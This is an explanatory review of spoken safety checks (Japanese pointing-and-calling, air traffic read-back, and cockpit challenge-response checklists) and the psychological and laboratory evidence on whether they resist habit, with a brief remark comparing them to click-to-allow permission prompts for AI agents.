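# Pointing-and-calling, read-back and checklists as ways to make people check before they confirm

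## What the procedures are and who confirms what to whom

Pointing-and-calling, read-back and the challenge-response checklist are ways of confirming something aloud in work where a small mistake can kill people. Japanese train crews point at a signal and call out its state. Pilots repeat a controller's instruction over the radio. Flight crews read a list aloud before take-off, and one pilot answers each item with the actual setting of the control or system. A nod or a "yes" would be quicker but would not show a colleague what the person had seen or heard.

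In pointing-and-calling, read-back and checklists, somebody says an expected phrase at an expected moment. The three procedures differ in who does the checking and what that person compares the words with, so they catch different mistakes.

### A driver at a signal

Pointing-and-calling (in Japanese *shisa kanko* or *yubisashi kosho*) means looking at an object, pointing at it and saying its name or state aloud before acting. A driver approaching a signal looks at it, stretches out an arm, points at it with the index finger and calls something like "Departure signal, clear!" before touching the controls. Shinohara, Naito, Matsui and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, describe this order as typical and add that Japanese industries have many variants. The Japan Times describes one for checking that a valve is open. The worker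 looks at the valve, sees that it is open and calls "Valve open!", then draws back the right hand, points in an exaggerated way and calls "OK!"

Workers can point at a number or a whole area. Drivers point at the speedometer and call "speed check, 80", according to Flight Safety Australia (2018), while platform attendants sweep an arm along the platform, following it with their eyes, before they declare it clear. They do it again as the train leaves, looking for passengers or bags caught in the doors.

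In the signal example, the driver makes the call and also checks it against the signal itself. Often nobody else is listening. For example, the conductor of a ten-car Tokyo commuter train stands alone in the rear cab and calls "Ten-car stop position, OK!" before opening the doors. If the caller misreads the object or doesn't look at it, the procedure includes no second person to catch the mistake.

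Pointing-and-calling seems to have started as an exchange between two people. Its exact origin is unclear, but The Japan Times tells the story of Yasoichi Hori, a steam-engine driver of the early 1900s who was losing his sight and feared that he would run past a signal. He began calling out each signal to his fireman, who confirmed it by calling back. By 1913 a railway manual included the exchange as *kanko oto*, "call and response". In *Pointing and Calling*, Nishiue Itsuki, a former train crew member, dates the addition of pointing to the late 1920s. He reports that Japanese National Railways first wrote it into its regulations in 1970, requiring staff to point as they called out signals.

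Nishiue also describes a mistake he made when he skipped a call. As a trainee, he thought the gestures were for show and just did what his seniors told him. Soon after he began working alone as a conductor, he gave the departure signal one minute early, without having called out the departure time. The driver noticed and kept the train where it was. Nishiue points out that leaving a minute early on a single-track line could have caused a collision.

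The practice spread from the railways to Japanese factories, construction sites, energy companies and logistics firms, helped by the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association, which has taught it since the 1980s. In 2008 The Japan Times found little interest abroad and quoted the psychologist Shigeru Haga on how hard it seemed to be to get foreign workers to do it. The columnist guessed that they felt silly. Japanese companies also had to work to get their staff past the embarrassment. *Pointing and Calling*, written later, reports that New York subway staff point and speak as they check the platform, that the French state railway and Chinese high-speed lines have added pointing to their training, and that East Japan Railway teaches the method to operators in Indonesia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

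### An altitude clearance

In a read-back, the receiver of a message repeats its content so that the sender can compare the repetition with the original. The sender's part, listening to the read-back and correcting any errors, is called the hearback.

Suppose a controller wants an aircraft to stay at 11,000 feet. She issues a clearance, which is an authorisation to proceed under stated conditions. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order for controllers, *Chapter 2. General Control*, she says the altitude digit by digit, as "one one thousand". The pilot answers "Maintain one one thousand" and adds the aircraft's call sign, so the controller can hear that the right aircraft took the message. If the pilot answered "one zero thousand" (10,000 feet), the controller would have to correct it at once. If she thinks the digits may cause confusion, the FAA allows her to say the altitude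 again as "eleven thousand".

The pilot reads back the clearance, and the controller checks it against the one she gave, which she remembers and normally also has in writing. In 2025, Pakistan presented a paper, *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback*, to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. The paper includes a form for auditing controllers. The auditor has to observe whether the controller compares the read-back with the notes on the flight strip, the slip that carries an aircraft's details and clearances.

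A correct read-back shows that the pilot has repeated the clearance accurately. It does not show the aircraft's actual altitude, whether 11,000 feet is safe, or whether the pilot will go on to select that altitude. A pilot can therefore read back a dangerous clearance correctly. *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, in the FAA's manual for pilots, makes the pilot separately responsible for accepting or refusing a clearance, and for requesting an amended one if the original would put the aircraft in jeopardy.

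The general name for such an exchange is closed-loop communication. The sender speaks, the receiver repeats, and the sender confirms or corrects. AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back* points out that people outside aviation skip the confirming step all the time, usually without much harm. In aviation the last step is often silent, because ICAO's general rule requires the controller to act on a wrong read-back but not to acknowledge a right one. A pilot who hears nothing further therefore cannot tell whether the controller listened or had already turned to the next aircraft.

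### Which clearances pilots must read back

The international rule is in ICAO's *Air Traffic Management*, in a version amended in November 2024. Flight crews shall read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction that they receive by voice. Some items they must always read back:

- route clearances;
- any permission or instruction to go onto a runway or use it, whether for landing, take-off, crossing or taxiing in either direction, and any order to stop short of one;
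- the runway in use, altimeter settings, the transponder codes that identify aircraft on radar, and instructions on level, heading and speed;
- transition levels, at which a descending crew resets its altimeters.

For other instructions, the crew may either read back or acknowledge, as long as the answer makes clear that they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the read-back and immediately correct any discrepancy. By default, ICAO does not require a spoken read-back of datalink messages, which are text messages that pilots answer by pressing a button. ICAO's meeting paper explains that a parallel standard extends the read-back duty to drivers of vehicles on the airfield. ICAO's auditors ask each member state how it ensures that controllers and pilots comply.

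The American rules for pilots are looser. The FAA says that pilots in the air "should" read back altitude assignments, vectors (headings that a controller assigns) and runway assignments, so that pilot and controller double-check the numbers. The firm requirement is to read back any instruction to hold short of a runway, which means to stop before entering it. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* lists this among the pilot's duties. *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks*, an FAA handout for pilot seminars, adds that the pilot need not repeat the controller's whole transmission word for word.

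Controllers have less discretion than pilots. An FAA order requires them to ensure that pilots acknowledge every clearance and instruction, that anything a pilot reads back is correct, and that pilots read back hold-short instructions. FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the revision of that order that took effect on July 9, 2026, lists no change to the paragraph containing these requirements.

### The flaps item before take-off

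In a challenge-response checklist, one person reads out an item and another checks it and answers with its state. The checklist that an airliner's crew runs before departure includes the flaps, which are wing panels that the crew extends so that the aircraft can fly at low speed. An airliner that tries to take off without extending its flaps may not climb.

The crew has normally set the flaps from memory, as part of a practised sequence of actions, before starting the checklist. FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) describes a procedure in which one pilot calls "Flaps" and the other verifies that the crew has done the item correctly, then gives the response. AINonline's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) quotes an exchange from a cockpit voice recorder in which the second officer, a third crew member on older airliners, read out "flaps" and the first officer answered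 "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The two fifteens should come from separate position indicators for the inboard and outboard flaps, and the green light from the indicator for the panels on the wing's leading edge.

That recording comes from an accident. The crew had not extended the flaps, so the instruments would have read zero, with no green light. The words spoken were the right ones for a correctly configured aircraft, so the second officer could not have detected the fault by listening.

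A checklist differs most from a read-back in how the listener can catch an error. A controller already knows the right answer, so he can catch a wrong number just by listening to the pilot. The pilot who calls "Flaps" knows what the setting should be but has to look at the panel to learn what it is. Whether that pilot looks depends on the airline. The FAA notes that the challenging pilot may also verify the item or may simply go on to the next one, and it recommends that both pilots verify critical items, including flaps. If the challenger keeps looking at the card, only one person checks the setting, as with the train driver. Some airlines even have the responding pilot point at the switch or indicator.

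The FAA prefers pilots to answer a checklist item with the actual setting rather than "set" or "checked", because having to state a value gives them a better opportunity to confirm it. For example, automatic brakes have half a dozen or more possible settings, so the pilot should name the one selected.

Airlines also differ over what a checklist is for. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA (Degani and Wiener, 1990), divides each item into three steps: reading or hearing it, accomplishing it, and responding to the outcome. Accomplishing an item can mean either doing the task or verifying that it is done. The Flight Safety Foundation calls a checklist used for doing tasks a "do list", on which the challenge is the signal to act, and one that gives a second look at finished work a "verification list". The difference is serious for flaps, because a crew that skips the item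 on a do list has not set them, while a crew that skips it on a verification list has lost only the second look. The FAA advises against depending on a checklist to start a change in the aircraft's configuration. For Degani and Wiener, a checklist's purposes also include mutual supervision and giving managers and regulators a form of quality control over pilots.

### What each one confirms

Pointing-and-calling makes one person check the actual state of things. Read-back lets a sender check whether a message arrived, and a checklist makes a crew check whether someone has done a task. The table compares these examples with a click alone.

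| Procedure | Who speaks | Who checks | Source of truth | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing-and-calling | The driver | The same driver | The signal | The driver may call from habit without reading the signal |
| Read-back | The pilot | The controller | The clearance she gave | The clearance may be a bad one, or the pilot may not follow it |
| Challenge-response checklist | One crew member asks, another answers | The one who answers, sometimes both | The controls and indicators | The answer may come from habit |
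| Click | Nobody | Perhaps nobody | Whatever the person chose to look at, if anything | Anything the person did not look at |

"Roger" is aviation's spoken counterpart to the click. An FAA seminar handout distinguishes acknowledgment, which tells the controller that the pilot received and understood the message, from read-back, which repeats the critical part so that both can verify it. A pilot who misheard an altitude can say "Roger" in good faith, and the controller then has nothing to compare with her clearance. The handout warns pilots not to "manufacture certainty" by saying "Roger" when an instruction is unclear. A click is even weaker evidence of understanding, since it shows only that someone pressed a button.

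An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself. It often shows the person supervising it a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse a single proposed action, usually with a click or a key press. The person is supposed to check that the proposal matches what they want done, but the agent receives the same "allow" whether or not they have read it.

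## Why speaking and pointing might hold attention, and why practice might undo it

A spoken call is a better check than a click only if speaking and pointing change what a person attends to, and still do so after years of the same calls. Psychologists have proposed several ways spoken procedures could hold attention, but research on practised skills suggests that the effect wears off.

### Four explanations for pointing-and-calling

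*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four explanations that researchers had offered for why pointing-and-calling reduces errors, and each leads to a different prediction.

One possible explanation is directed attention, meaning that pointing at an object makes the worker turn to it on purpose. Haga adds that pointing lifts the worker from "phase II" to "phase III" of consciousness, roughly from relaxed to fully alert on a scale that Japanese safety trainers use. If so, people who point should look at the target more often and for longer than people who don't, even if nobody speaks. They should also be better at noticing that something is wrong with it. Noticing is the harder test, because a person can look straight at a dial without taking in the reading. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, describes eye-tracking studies at NASA in which pilots sometimes did not look, and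 sometimes looked but saw what they expected, which psychologists call expectation bias.

Another explanation is that seeing, pointing, speaking and hearing each provide a check on the others. If so, pointing and calling together should prevent more errors than either alone, and drowning out the caller's voice should remove part of the benefit. But the call depends on what the caller saw. A driver who misreads a red signal as green will say "clear" and hear "clear". Hearing the call might alert him that he has misspoken or is reaching for the wrong lever, but it gives him no new information about the signal. This mechanism should therefore mainly help people who have seen correctly but are about to act wrongly.

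Speaking and moving may also make people more alert. If this explains the benefit, the content of the call should hardly matter, and pointing at the floor while reciting a line of a song should work almost as well. Tired workers should benefit most, and they should also take more care with nearby objects they did not point at.

The remaining explanation is that pointing and calling take up time between seeing something and acting on it, which keeps people from rushing into the wrong action. If so, a silent wait of the same length should work just as well. But *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* describes Japanese workplaces with so many signals to call out that workers may become overloaded and make mistakes because they are short of time.

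Haga considered it untested whether pointing and calling works by directing attention, combining several senses or raising arousal. Only the idea that it works by making people pause had some support, from reaction times in one of his earlier experiments. He then tested part of the attention hypothesis and found that students who pointed looked at the target more reliably.

Researchers have not fully agreed on the list of mechanisms. When Shinohara and colleagues summarised Haga's earlier work, they included better memory for the target and left out the pause. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012) listed five functions in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* and built training software with tasks that let learners experience each one. A worker who uses the full procedure gets all of them at once, so a lower error rate cannot show which of them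 reduced errors.

### How a call might interrupt a routine

Shinohara and colleagues start from a general model of action that the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed in 1986. In this model, what a person perceives triggers schemas, which are stored routines for acting. Several schemas may compete, and a largely automatic process called contention scheduling selects which of them runs. This process is enough for familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones a supervisory attentional system controls the choice deliberately.

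Suppose a driver leaves the same station every morning under a green signal, and the closing of the doors triggers his routine for departing. One morning the signal is red. He may start the train anyway, even though he knows what a red signal means, because nothing about the scene is strange enough to engage the supervisory system. Psychologists call this kind of error an action slip.

Shinohara and colleagues propose that pointing fixes visual attention on the place where the information is, while calling engages the supervisory system. They base the claim about calling on earlier experiments in which people switched back and forth between tasks. People did worse when they had to keep repeating an irrelevant word, which suggests that they normally use inner speech to recall the next rule. Saying a relevant word aloud might then help them retrieve the right rule. It might also let the supervisory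 system intervene in an action that would otherwise run automatically.

If this is correct, calling should help most when the right response keeps changing. Shinohara and colleagues tested this by having 20 people judge pairs of digits by one of three rules. A cue just before the digits showed which rule applied. When the rule changed from trial to trial, participants responded faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out, and they were just as accurate.

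The result fits the idea that a call helps people to retrieve a rule. It is weaker evidence that a call can stop a practised routine, since accuracy did not improve. Each participant also made only about 400 responses, which is very little practice compared with a driver's career. A call can become a schema too. After thousands of repetitions, the sight of the signal post might set off the word "clear" just as the closing doors set off the departure.

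### Better memory is not a better check

People remember words they have read aloud better than words they have read silently, a well-documented finding that psychologists call the production effect. MacLeod, Gopie and colleagues, who named it in 2010, describe a 1972 experiment in which people studied lists of 100 words. Those who read half the list aloud later recognised the spoken words about 10% better than the silent ones. However, people who read the whole list aloud did no better than people who read it all silently. Later researchers did find a benefit from reading a whole list aloud, but usually a much smaller one.

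The usual explanation is that spoken words stand out against silent ones. They stand out less when everything is spoken, and a person who always says the same thing may gain nothing. MacLeod and colleagues also had people say "yes" aloud to words instead of reading them out, and found no advantage over silent reading. The same may apply to a crew that answers "checked" to item after item.

People remember a phrase such as "clap your hands" better when they perform the action than when they only read the phrase. This is called the enactment effect. Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes reviewed 145 behavioural studies in *The Enactment Effect* (2022) and found an average gain of 1.23 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. By comparison, *The generation effect* (2007), a review of 86 studies, found a gain of 0.40 standard deviations from producing an answer instead of reading it.

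The figure for enactment can't be assumed to hold for pointing-and-calling, because pointing at a valve is different from turning it. Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes also attribute the gain mainly to planning the action, and only secondarily to moving. Shinohara and colleagues describe a variant closer to enactment, in which people who rehearsed the action each instruction called for while pointing and calling remembered the instructions better.

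Remembering is different from checking. A check succeeds if the person compares the actual state with the required one and notices any difference at the time, whereas a memory test measures what the person can recall or recognise afterwards. A good memory prevents some errors, such as forgetting a heading before dialling it in, but a pilot who reads a misheard heading back aloud will, if anything, remember the wrong heading better.

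Reading aloud also does not reliably improve understanding. Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, had people read short passages, some aloud and some silently, and then answer multiple-choice questions. On questions about facts stated in the passage, reading aloud raised the average score from 72% to 81% in the first experiment, with 47 students, and from 81% to 85% in the third, with 151 people online. The first experiment also showed a gain on questions that required an inference or a grasp of the main idea, but three larger experiments did not confirm it. Realising that a correctly heard clearance is dangerous seems more like answering an inference question than a factual one.

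### What repetition does to a check

The opposing theory concerns automaticity, in which a practised action runs with little attention. Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, reports general agreement that it develops with experience. For it to develop, the same cue has to call for the same response again and again. A beginner has to think about each step, while an expert's performance is fast, much the same every time, and hard to alter at will.

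The instance theory of automaticity describes how this could happen. Every repetition leaves a memory of the cue and the answer that went with it. At first, people can work out the answer faster than they can remember it. After enough repetitions, they remember the answer before they can work it out.

A checklist provides almost ideal training of this kind. The same answer follows the same word flight after flight, and it is nearly always correct. In time, a pilot who hears "flaps" may answer "set" before he has looked at the gauge. This would be a rote response, in which the pilot says the correct words from habit without making the check they are supposed to report. Barshi, a research psychologist at NASA, compares the practised checklist to a song whose tune pilots follow without paying attention to the words. He also thinks the job makes contradictory demands, because pilots want to be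 experts who work quickly and with little effort, yet they have to run the checklist slowly and with full attention.

Barshi and Healy (1993) had tested part of this idea almost thirty years earlier, in *Checklist Procedures and the Cost of Automaticity*. They ran three pen-and-paper experiments in which people proofread sets of multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a spoken checklist. The problems came either in the same order in every set or in an order that changed from set to set. The first experiment timed the proofreading to test whether a fixed order encourages automaticity. In the second, the researchers planted errors, and people caught significantly more of them when the order varied. The third added alerts meant to keep the routine from forming, and people who received them also caught significantly more errors than people working through a fixed order.

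Proofreading sums is very different from running a checklist, because a wrong product is on the page, whereas a pilot has to look away from the card to find the flap setting. But people know what is coming next in both tasks, and the experiments isolate that feature. Woltz and Gardner, in *Errors in Skilled Performance*, found in three studies that people remember the order in which they apply mental operations, independently of the particular problems they worked on. So a crew might slip into a routine even if the correct settings differ on every flight, because the checks still come in the same order. Airlines can't simply shuffle the list, though, because some items have to come before others and a familiar order helps an interrupted crew find its place.

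### Speaking while thinking about something else

Speaking may not keep the mind from drifting, even though it takes mental effort and speakers hear their own voices. In *Thinking one thing, saying another*, Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues (2013) had 74 students read a Sherlock Holmes story of about 5,000 words one sentence at a time, half of them aloud and half silently. The computer interrupted each student 15 times to ask whether their mind had just been wandering. The students reading aloud said yes 32% of the time, compared with 21% for the silent readers. The two groups understood the story about equally well, answering 57% and 54% of the questions correctly.

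It is uncertain whether reading aloud makes minds wander more. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and other researchers have suggested that reading aloud may reduce mind-wandering. There is stronger evidence that people can read aloud fluently while thinking about something else.

Listeners could barely tell when a reader's mind was wandering. Franklin and colleagues played recordings to 26 people, each of whom heard one of two readers who had reported drifting half the time. The listeners judged whether the reader's mind had been wandering at the points where the computer had interrupted the reading. They were right 52.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The readers' voices became slightly louder and more even in volume when their minds wandered, but the listeners made little or no use of this. A controller or fellow pilot who hears the right words in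 a normal tone probably can't tell either.

The story gave the students every word they had to say, just as a checklist does for the pilot who reads it out, or a screen does for anyone repeating a sentence from it. The pilot who answers the checklist has to find the words on the instruments or in memory.

The same worry applies to double checks in hospitals, where staff read out and answer the details of a treatment before they give it. Toft and Mascie-Taylor (2005) argued that people can carry out such a check automatically and become convinced that a treatment is safe when it is not. They called this involuntary automaticity. Toft and Gooderham, in *Involuntary automaticity* (2009), contrast it with skills such as driving, where people know that they are acting automatically. Staff in a state of involuntary automaticity believe that they are concentrating, but give each item only superficial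 attention. Toft and Gooderham attribute it to heavy workloads, tight deadlines and stress.

Neither paper measures how often this happens. Toft and Gooderham's main example is Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old who received 19 consecutive overdoses of radiotherapy at a Glasgow cancer centre in 2006. They argue that conditions at the centre resembled those that promote involuntary automaticity. Even if they did, that does not show what the staff were attending to, and the official inspectors declined to speculate about psychology. People can also miss an error because they lack time or knowledge. To test the theory, researchers would need evidence of attention apart from the error itself, such as a record of where the checkers looked. Asking the checkers would not help, because if the theory is right, they would sincerely say they had been concentrating.

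### Which spoken checks should resist habit

If both lines of research are broadly right, practice should weaken some benefits of a spoken check faster than others. A habitual call still takes a moment and an arm movement, so the pause and any gain in arousal could partly survive. Directed attention is easier to lose, since a driver can learn to point at a familiar place without reading what is there. The supervisory system's involvement seems easiest to lose, because the system responds to the unfamiliar and a call that somebody makes fifty times a day is familiar.

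An answer that the speaker has to look up should take longest to become automatic, which supports the FAA's preference for actual settings over "set" or "checked". But the answer has to vary between flights. If a crew always takes off with flaps at fifteen, "fifteen" becomes as easy to recite as "set".

Changing the order or wording should also help, judging by Barshi and Healy's results, because people can no longer prepare the next answer before taking in the question. It is unclear how long the benefit would last, since staff might get used to a few rotating versions much as they got used to the original.

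Spoken checks should also hold attention better when they are rare. Workers who make a call only at a few dangerous moments get less practice at saying it without thinking, and the call stands out from everything they do in silence. This is a reason not to attach a spoken check to every small action. But when faults are rare, attention is harder to hold. Crews almost always set the flaps, so a pilot who answers without looking is almost always right, and may go for years without a flight on which that answer is wrong.

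## Laboratory experiments on pointing-and-calling

Articles about Japanese railways often report that pointing-and-calling cuts mistakes by 85%. *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things*, for example, credits it with reducing "workplace errors by up to 85 percent" and cites a 1996 study. In that experiment, people matched buttons to coloured circles in a laboratory, not a workplace.

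### The experiment behind the 85%

Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute (RTRI) ran the experiment in 1994, and Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) published it as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants had to press the button of the matching colour as quickly and accurately as they could. Haga (2017) explains in *How can psychology contribute to safety?* that the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group pointed and called out the colour before pressing, one only pointed, one only called, and one just pressed the button.

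Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives the error rates of all four groups in a safety guide for care facilities. The last column is calculated from these rates.

| Before pressing | Wrong presses per 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | – |
| Calling only | 1.00 | 58% |
| Pointing only | 0.75 | 68% |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 | 84% |

The full procedure therefore reduced errors by 84%, from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 presses, or from about one wrong press in 42 to one in 263. The Japan Times rounded the reduction to "almost 85 percent" in 2008, and later writers dropped the "almost".

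People who both pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than any other group. People who only called had less than half the error rate of people who did neither, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap that large could be chance, so the percentages in the table must be rough. Each participant worked under only one condition, so a few careless people in one group could have shifted its average. Neither Haga nor the ministry's guide gives the number of participants, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 84%.

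Pointing and calling seem to have reduced errors independently, with no sign that either strengthened the other. If pointing left 32% of errors and calling left 42% of those, about 0.32 errors per 100 would remain, close to the 0.38 that the researchers observed.

Haga and his colleagues based their experiment on a similar one that Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita ran in 1965 and called preliminary. *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* describes the earlier experiment, in which participants responded to one of five visual signals in random order, after pointing, calling, doing both or doing neither. Doing both significantly reduced errors. The agreement between the two experiments is reassuring, but their tasks were nearly the same, so they cannot show that the effect extends to other tasks.

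The 1996 paper's second experiment, which gets less attention, was on errors people make when an inappropriate signal prompts them to respond. This is closer to the case of a driver who starts the train because the doors have closed. Pointing-and-calling significantly reduced these errors too.

### Did people simply slow down?

If the procedure works by making people pause, those who pointed and called should have pressed the button later. Haga cited the 1996 reaction times in 2007 as some support for this idea, but ten years later reported no significant difference between the groups.

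Both statements could be true if the people who pointed and called were somewhat slower on average, but individuals varied too much for the difference to be significant. That is only a guess, and such a difference would be weak support for the explanation. It would also be odd if stretching out an arm and naming a colour added no clear delay to a task people were trying to do fast.

Better evidence comes from five later RTRI experiments, each of which tested one proposed function of the procedure. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) reports on the experiments, and *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), a transport safety newsletter from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes the tasks. To test the pause, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of numbers in which the larger number could be in smaller print. Participants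 had to choose either the larger value or the larger print, and the rule changed between trials. They made fewer errors when they pointed.

The researchers then had people attend to the task for one second before answering, without pointing. These people made about as few errors as those who had pointed, so a second of attention was enough in this task without the gesture. An idle wait might not have worked as well, since the instruction was to attend, but the researchers do not appear to have tested one.

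### Pointing and where people look

Pointing seems to direct the eyes. In *The effect of “Finger-pointing and Call” on orientation of visual attention*, Shinohara, Morimoto and Kubota (2009) had people point and call at a cue that showed where a target was about to appear. This helped them detect the target, and most of the benefit came from pointing. In one of the RTRI experiments, 29 people counted scattered dots on paper more accurately when they pointed.

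Haga's 2007 experiment measured eye movements. Twenty students saw a triangle or a square to the left or right of the centre of a screen, followed by another shape in the middle, and clicked if the two matched. Haga told half of them to point at every shape and the other half to keep still. Nobody was allowed to speak. Those who pointed looked directly at the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for those who kept still. When they did look at it, they also looked for longer, 0.45 seconds compared with 0.37.

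Despite the extra looking, the students who pointed were right 97% of the time and the others 98%. Haga had expected no improvement, because he had deliberately made the shapes easy to tell apart from the corner of the eye. On the last of the 60 trials, without warning, he made the first shape a triangle with a gap at one corner. He predicted that more of the students who pointed would notice the gap. Three out of ten did, compared with two out of ten in the other group.

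With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. But seven of the students who pointed did not notice the gap, and since they almost always looked at the shape, most of them had probably looked straight at the gap. They were checking whether the shape was a triangle or a square, and they saw a triangle. A train driver who points at a signal to check its colour might likewise fail to notice that it belongs to the next track.

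Pointing reduced errors in some conditions of a harder visual task. Japanese healthcare workers customarily point at drug names and prescriptions as they prepare medicines, and Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) tested this habit in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*. Sixteen people scanned four drug names and decided as quickly as possible whether a target name was among them. Pointing made them look at each name more often and for longer, but it reduced errors only when a single name resembled the target. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that the benefit becomes visible when people already make relatively many errors.

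### What calling adds

In the largest of the RTRI experiments, 118 people saw a circle every second. They were told to press a button when the circle was black and do nothing when it was white. Most of the circles were black, so people got used to pressing. When they called out each signal, they were less likely to press at a white one by mistake. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of a driver who departs by routine against a red signal.

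The newsletter from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism attributes the improvement to people hearing themselves, which gives them a second check. Speaking may also have made people press later, and a short delay makes it easier to withhold a response. The researchers would have needed a group that waited silently before pressing in order to separate the effect of hearing from the effect of delay.

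Calling had mixed effects on memory. In another RTRI experiment, 48 people pressed buttons to match a series of about 11 coloured circles, then said whether the last circle was the same colour as an earlier one. People who had called out the colours did better when the earlier circle was the one just before the last, but worse when it was three back. The newsletter concludes that people may do better at their own pace and in their own way in complicated, unfamiliar situations. A crew member who has to keep several things in mind might therefore remember the earlier ones less well after calling out the latest.

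Workers in industrial plants also use pointing-and-calling on written instructions, before they get to the machine. Takahashi and Haga tested this in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* with 16 students, who had four seconds to memorise a machine's name, its model number and a four-digit setting. After a distracting task of one or 30 seconds, they had to find the machine among 16 that differed only in model number, then type in the setting. The students made fewer errors when they had pointed at the instruction and read it aloud.

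Pointing and calling helped the students recall the setting but not pick out the right machine, so a worker who points and calls at an instruction might remember the number correctly and still enter it on the wrong pump. Comments from some students also suggested that the procedure had got in the way of memorising.

In the 2013 experiment on switching between rules, calling made people faster but no more accurate, which is harder to reconcile with the RTRI result. Participants answered wrongly 2.5% of the time overall, close to the 2.38% of the RTRI group that used no procedure, so there were errors for the procedure to prevent. The results may differ because of what people pointed at. In the RTRI experiment, they pointed and called at the circle they were about to respond to. In the rule-switching experiment, they did so at the cue for the rule, and nothing made them look more carefully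 at the digits that followed. If that is the reason, calling helps prevent errors in the step it is attached to but does little for the next one. *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* found no increase in the workload that participants reported, so the procedure did not seem to take much effort.

### An hour of watching, and working against the clock

Most of these experiments gave people little time to get tired or bored. An exception is the RTRI test of alertness, in which about 20 people watched a screen for an hour. A signal appeared once a minute. Nearly all the signals were dummies to ignore, and people had to press a button when the rare target appeared. The researchers analysed the second half-hour. People who pointed with a slightly extended arm and called in a moderate voice made fewer errors than people who did neither, but people who stretched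 out their arm and called loudly made more.

The newsletter attributes this to fatigue. Japanese safety training favours the vigorous form. The guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches workers to thrust out a straight arm and call clearly. For care staff who can't shout or gesture in front of residents, it suggests silently touching the object instead. The guide prints the RTRI chart beside this advice, though no group in that experiment touched anything silently. Even the transport newsletter recommends a straight arm and a loud voice when attention tends to drift. That may be right for an occasional check, but the hour-long test gives a reason to avoid it where checks are frequent.

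In *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, an Osaka University thesis, Kajita had people do a matching task under time pressure and found that pointing-and-calling still reduced errors. But part of the task involved searching for items, so pointing may have reduced errors simply by making the search easier. She then changed the task and recorded whether people kept pointing, calling, and turning their face properly towards the text they were checking.

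Without time pressure, people got faster with practice but left nothing out. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling, but later in the task they began to skip the looking. Kajita suggests that they may have found looking a nuisance or skipped it deliberately to save time.

This is the most worrying finding in the laboratory work, because looking is the only part that brings in information about the object. It is also the part whose absence a supervisor is least likely to notice, since the person still points and speaks. A deadline was enough to produce this behaviour in the participants, without years of habit. The finding comes from one student experiment and needs repeating, preferably with eye-tracking, since people can look at something without turning their face to it.

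### From button presses to working crews

The experiments support the claim that pointing at the right object and naming it tends to reduce slips when people do a simple, unfamiliar task for a short time. It is much less certain how far this applies to a driver with twenty years' service.

The most important difference is that people in the RTRI experiment had to look at each circle to name its colour, because the circles came in random order. A driver who passes the same green signal every morning could call "clear" from memory. The experiment therefore could not measure whether people still read the signal before they speak once the call has become a habit.

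Error rates are another difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver misreads one signal in 10,000. Even if the procedure removed 84% of those errors, it would prevent less than one misreading per 10,000 signals, rather than two per 100. The procedure could still be worthwhile if a misread signal can kill people. But researchers would have to observe well over 100,000 signals with the procedure, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This may be one reason the experiments use fast, artificial tasks on which people make many mistakes.

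In 2015, RTRI and Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board tested pointing-and-calling in a train simulator. Sato and Bowler, in *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, had nine working British train drivers drive simulated routes with and without it. On one route, the drivers saw only one signal at a time. Another route included complex locations with more than two signals in view, where it is easier to read the wrong one. Pointing-and-calling had a small effect. The drivers thought it was better suited to the places with several signals.

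With only nine drivers, a "small" effect could easily be no effect, or one large enough to be useful. The drivers were also experts at their job but new to pointing-and-calling, whereas Japanese crews are experts at both. Still, the drivers' preference is sensible and fits Mitobe and Higuchi's suggestion about drug names, that pointing is most likely to help where there is a real chance of picking the wrong thing.

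Researchers are still studying how experienced crews direct their gaze during a check. In *車掌の安全確認時における視線行動の分析と熟練度による比較*, Kuratomo and Kikuchi (2026) note that earlier work had described differences between the gaze of novice and expert train conductors only qualitatively, and they set out to measure them. Such measurements could show whether experts still look at what they call out.

Crews get little feedback on whether the procedure works. According to the transport newsletter, telling a red light from a green one is easy and a check after finishing a job rarely finds anything wrong, so workers don't feel that they are preventing errors and the practice tends to become an empty formality. Shigemori and colleagues found that conductors and train operators were more convinced of the method after using the team's training software. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the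 training reduced mistakes.

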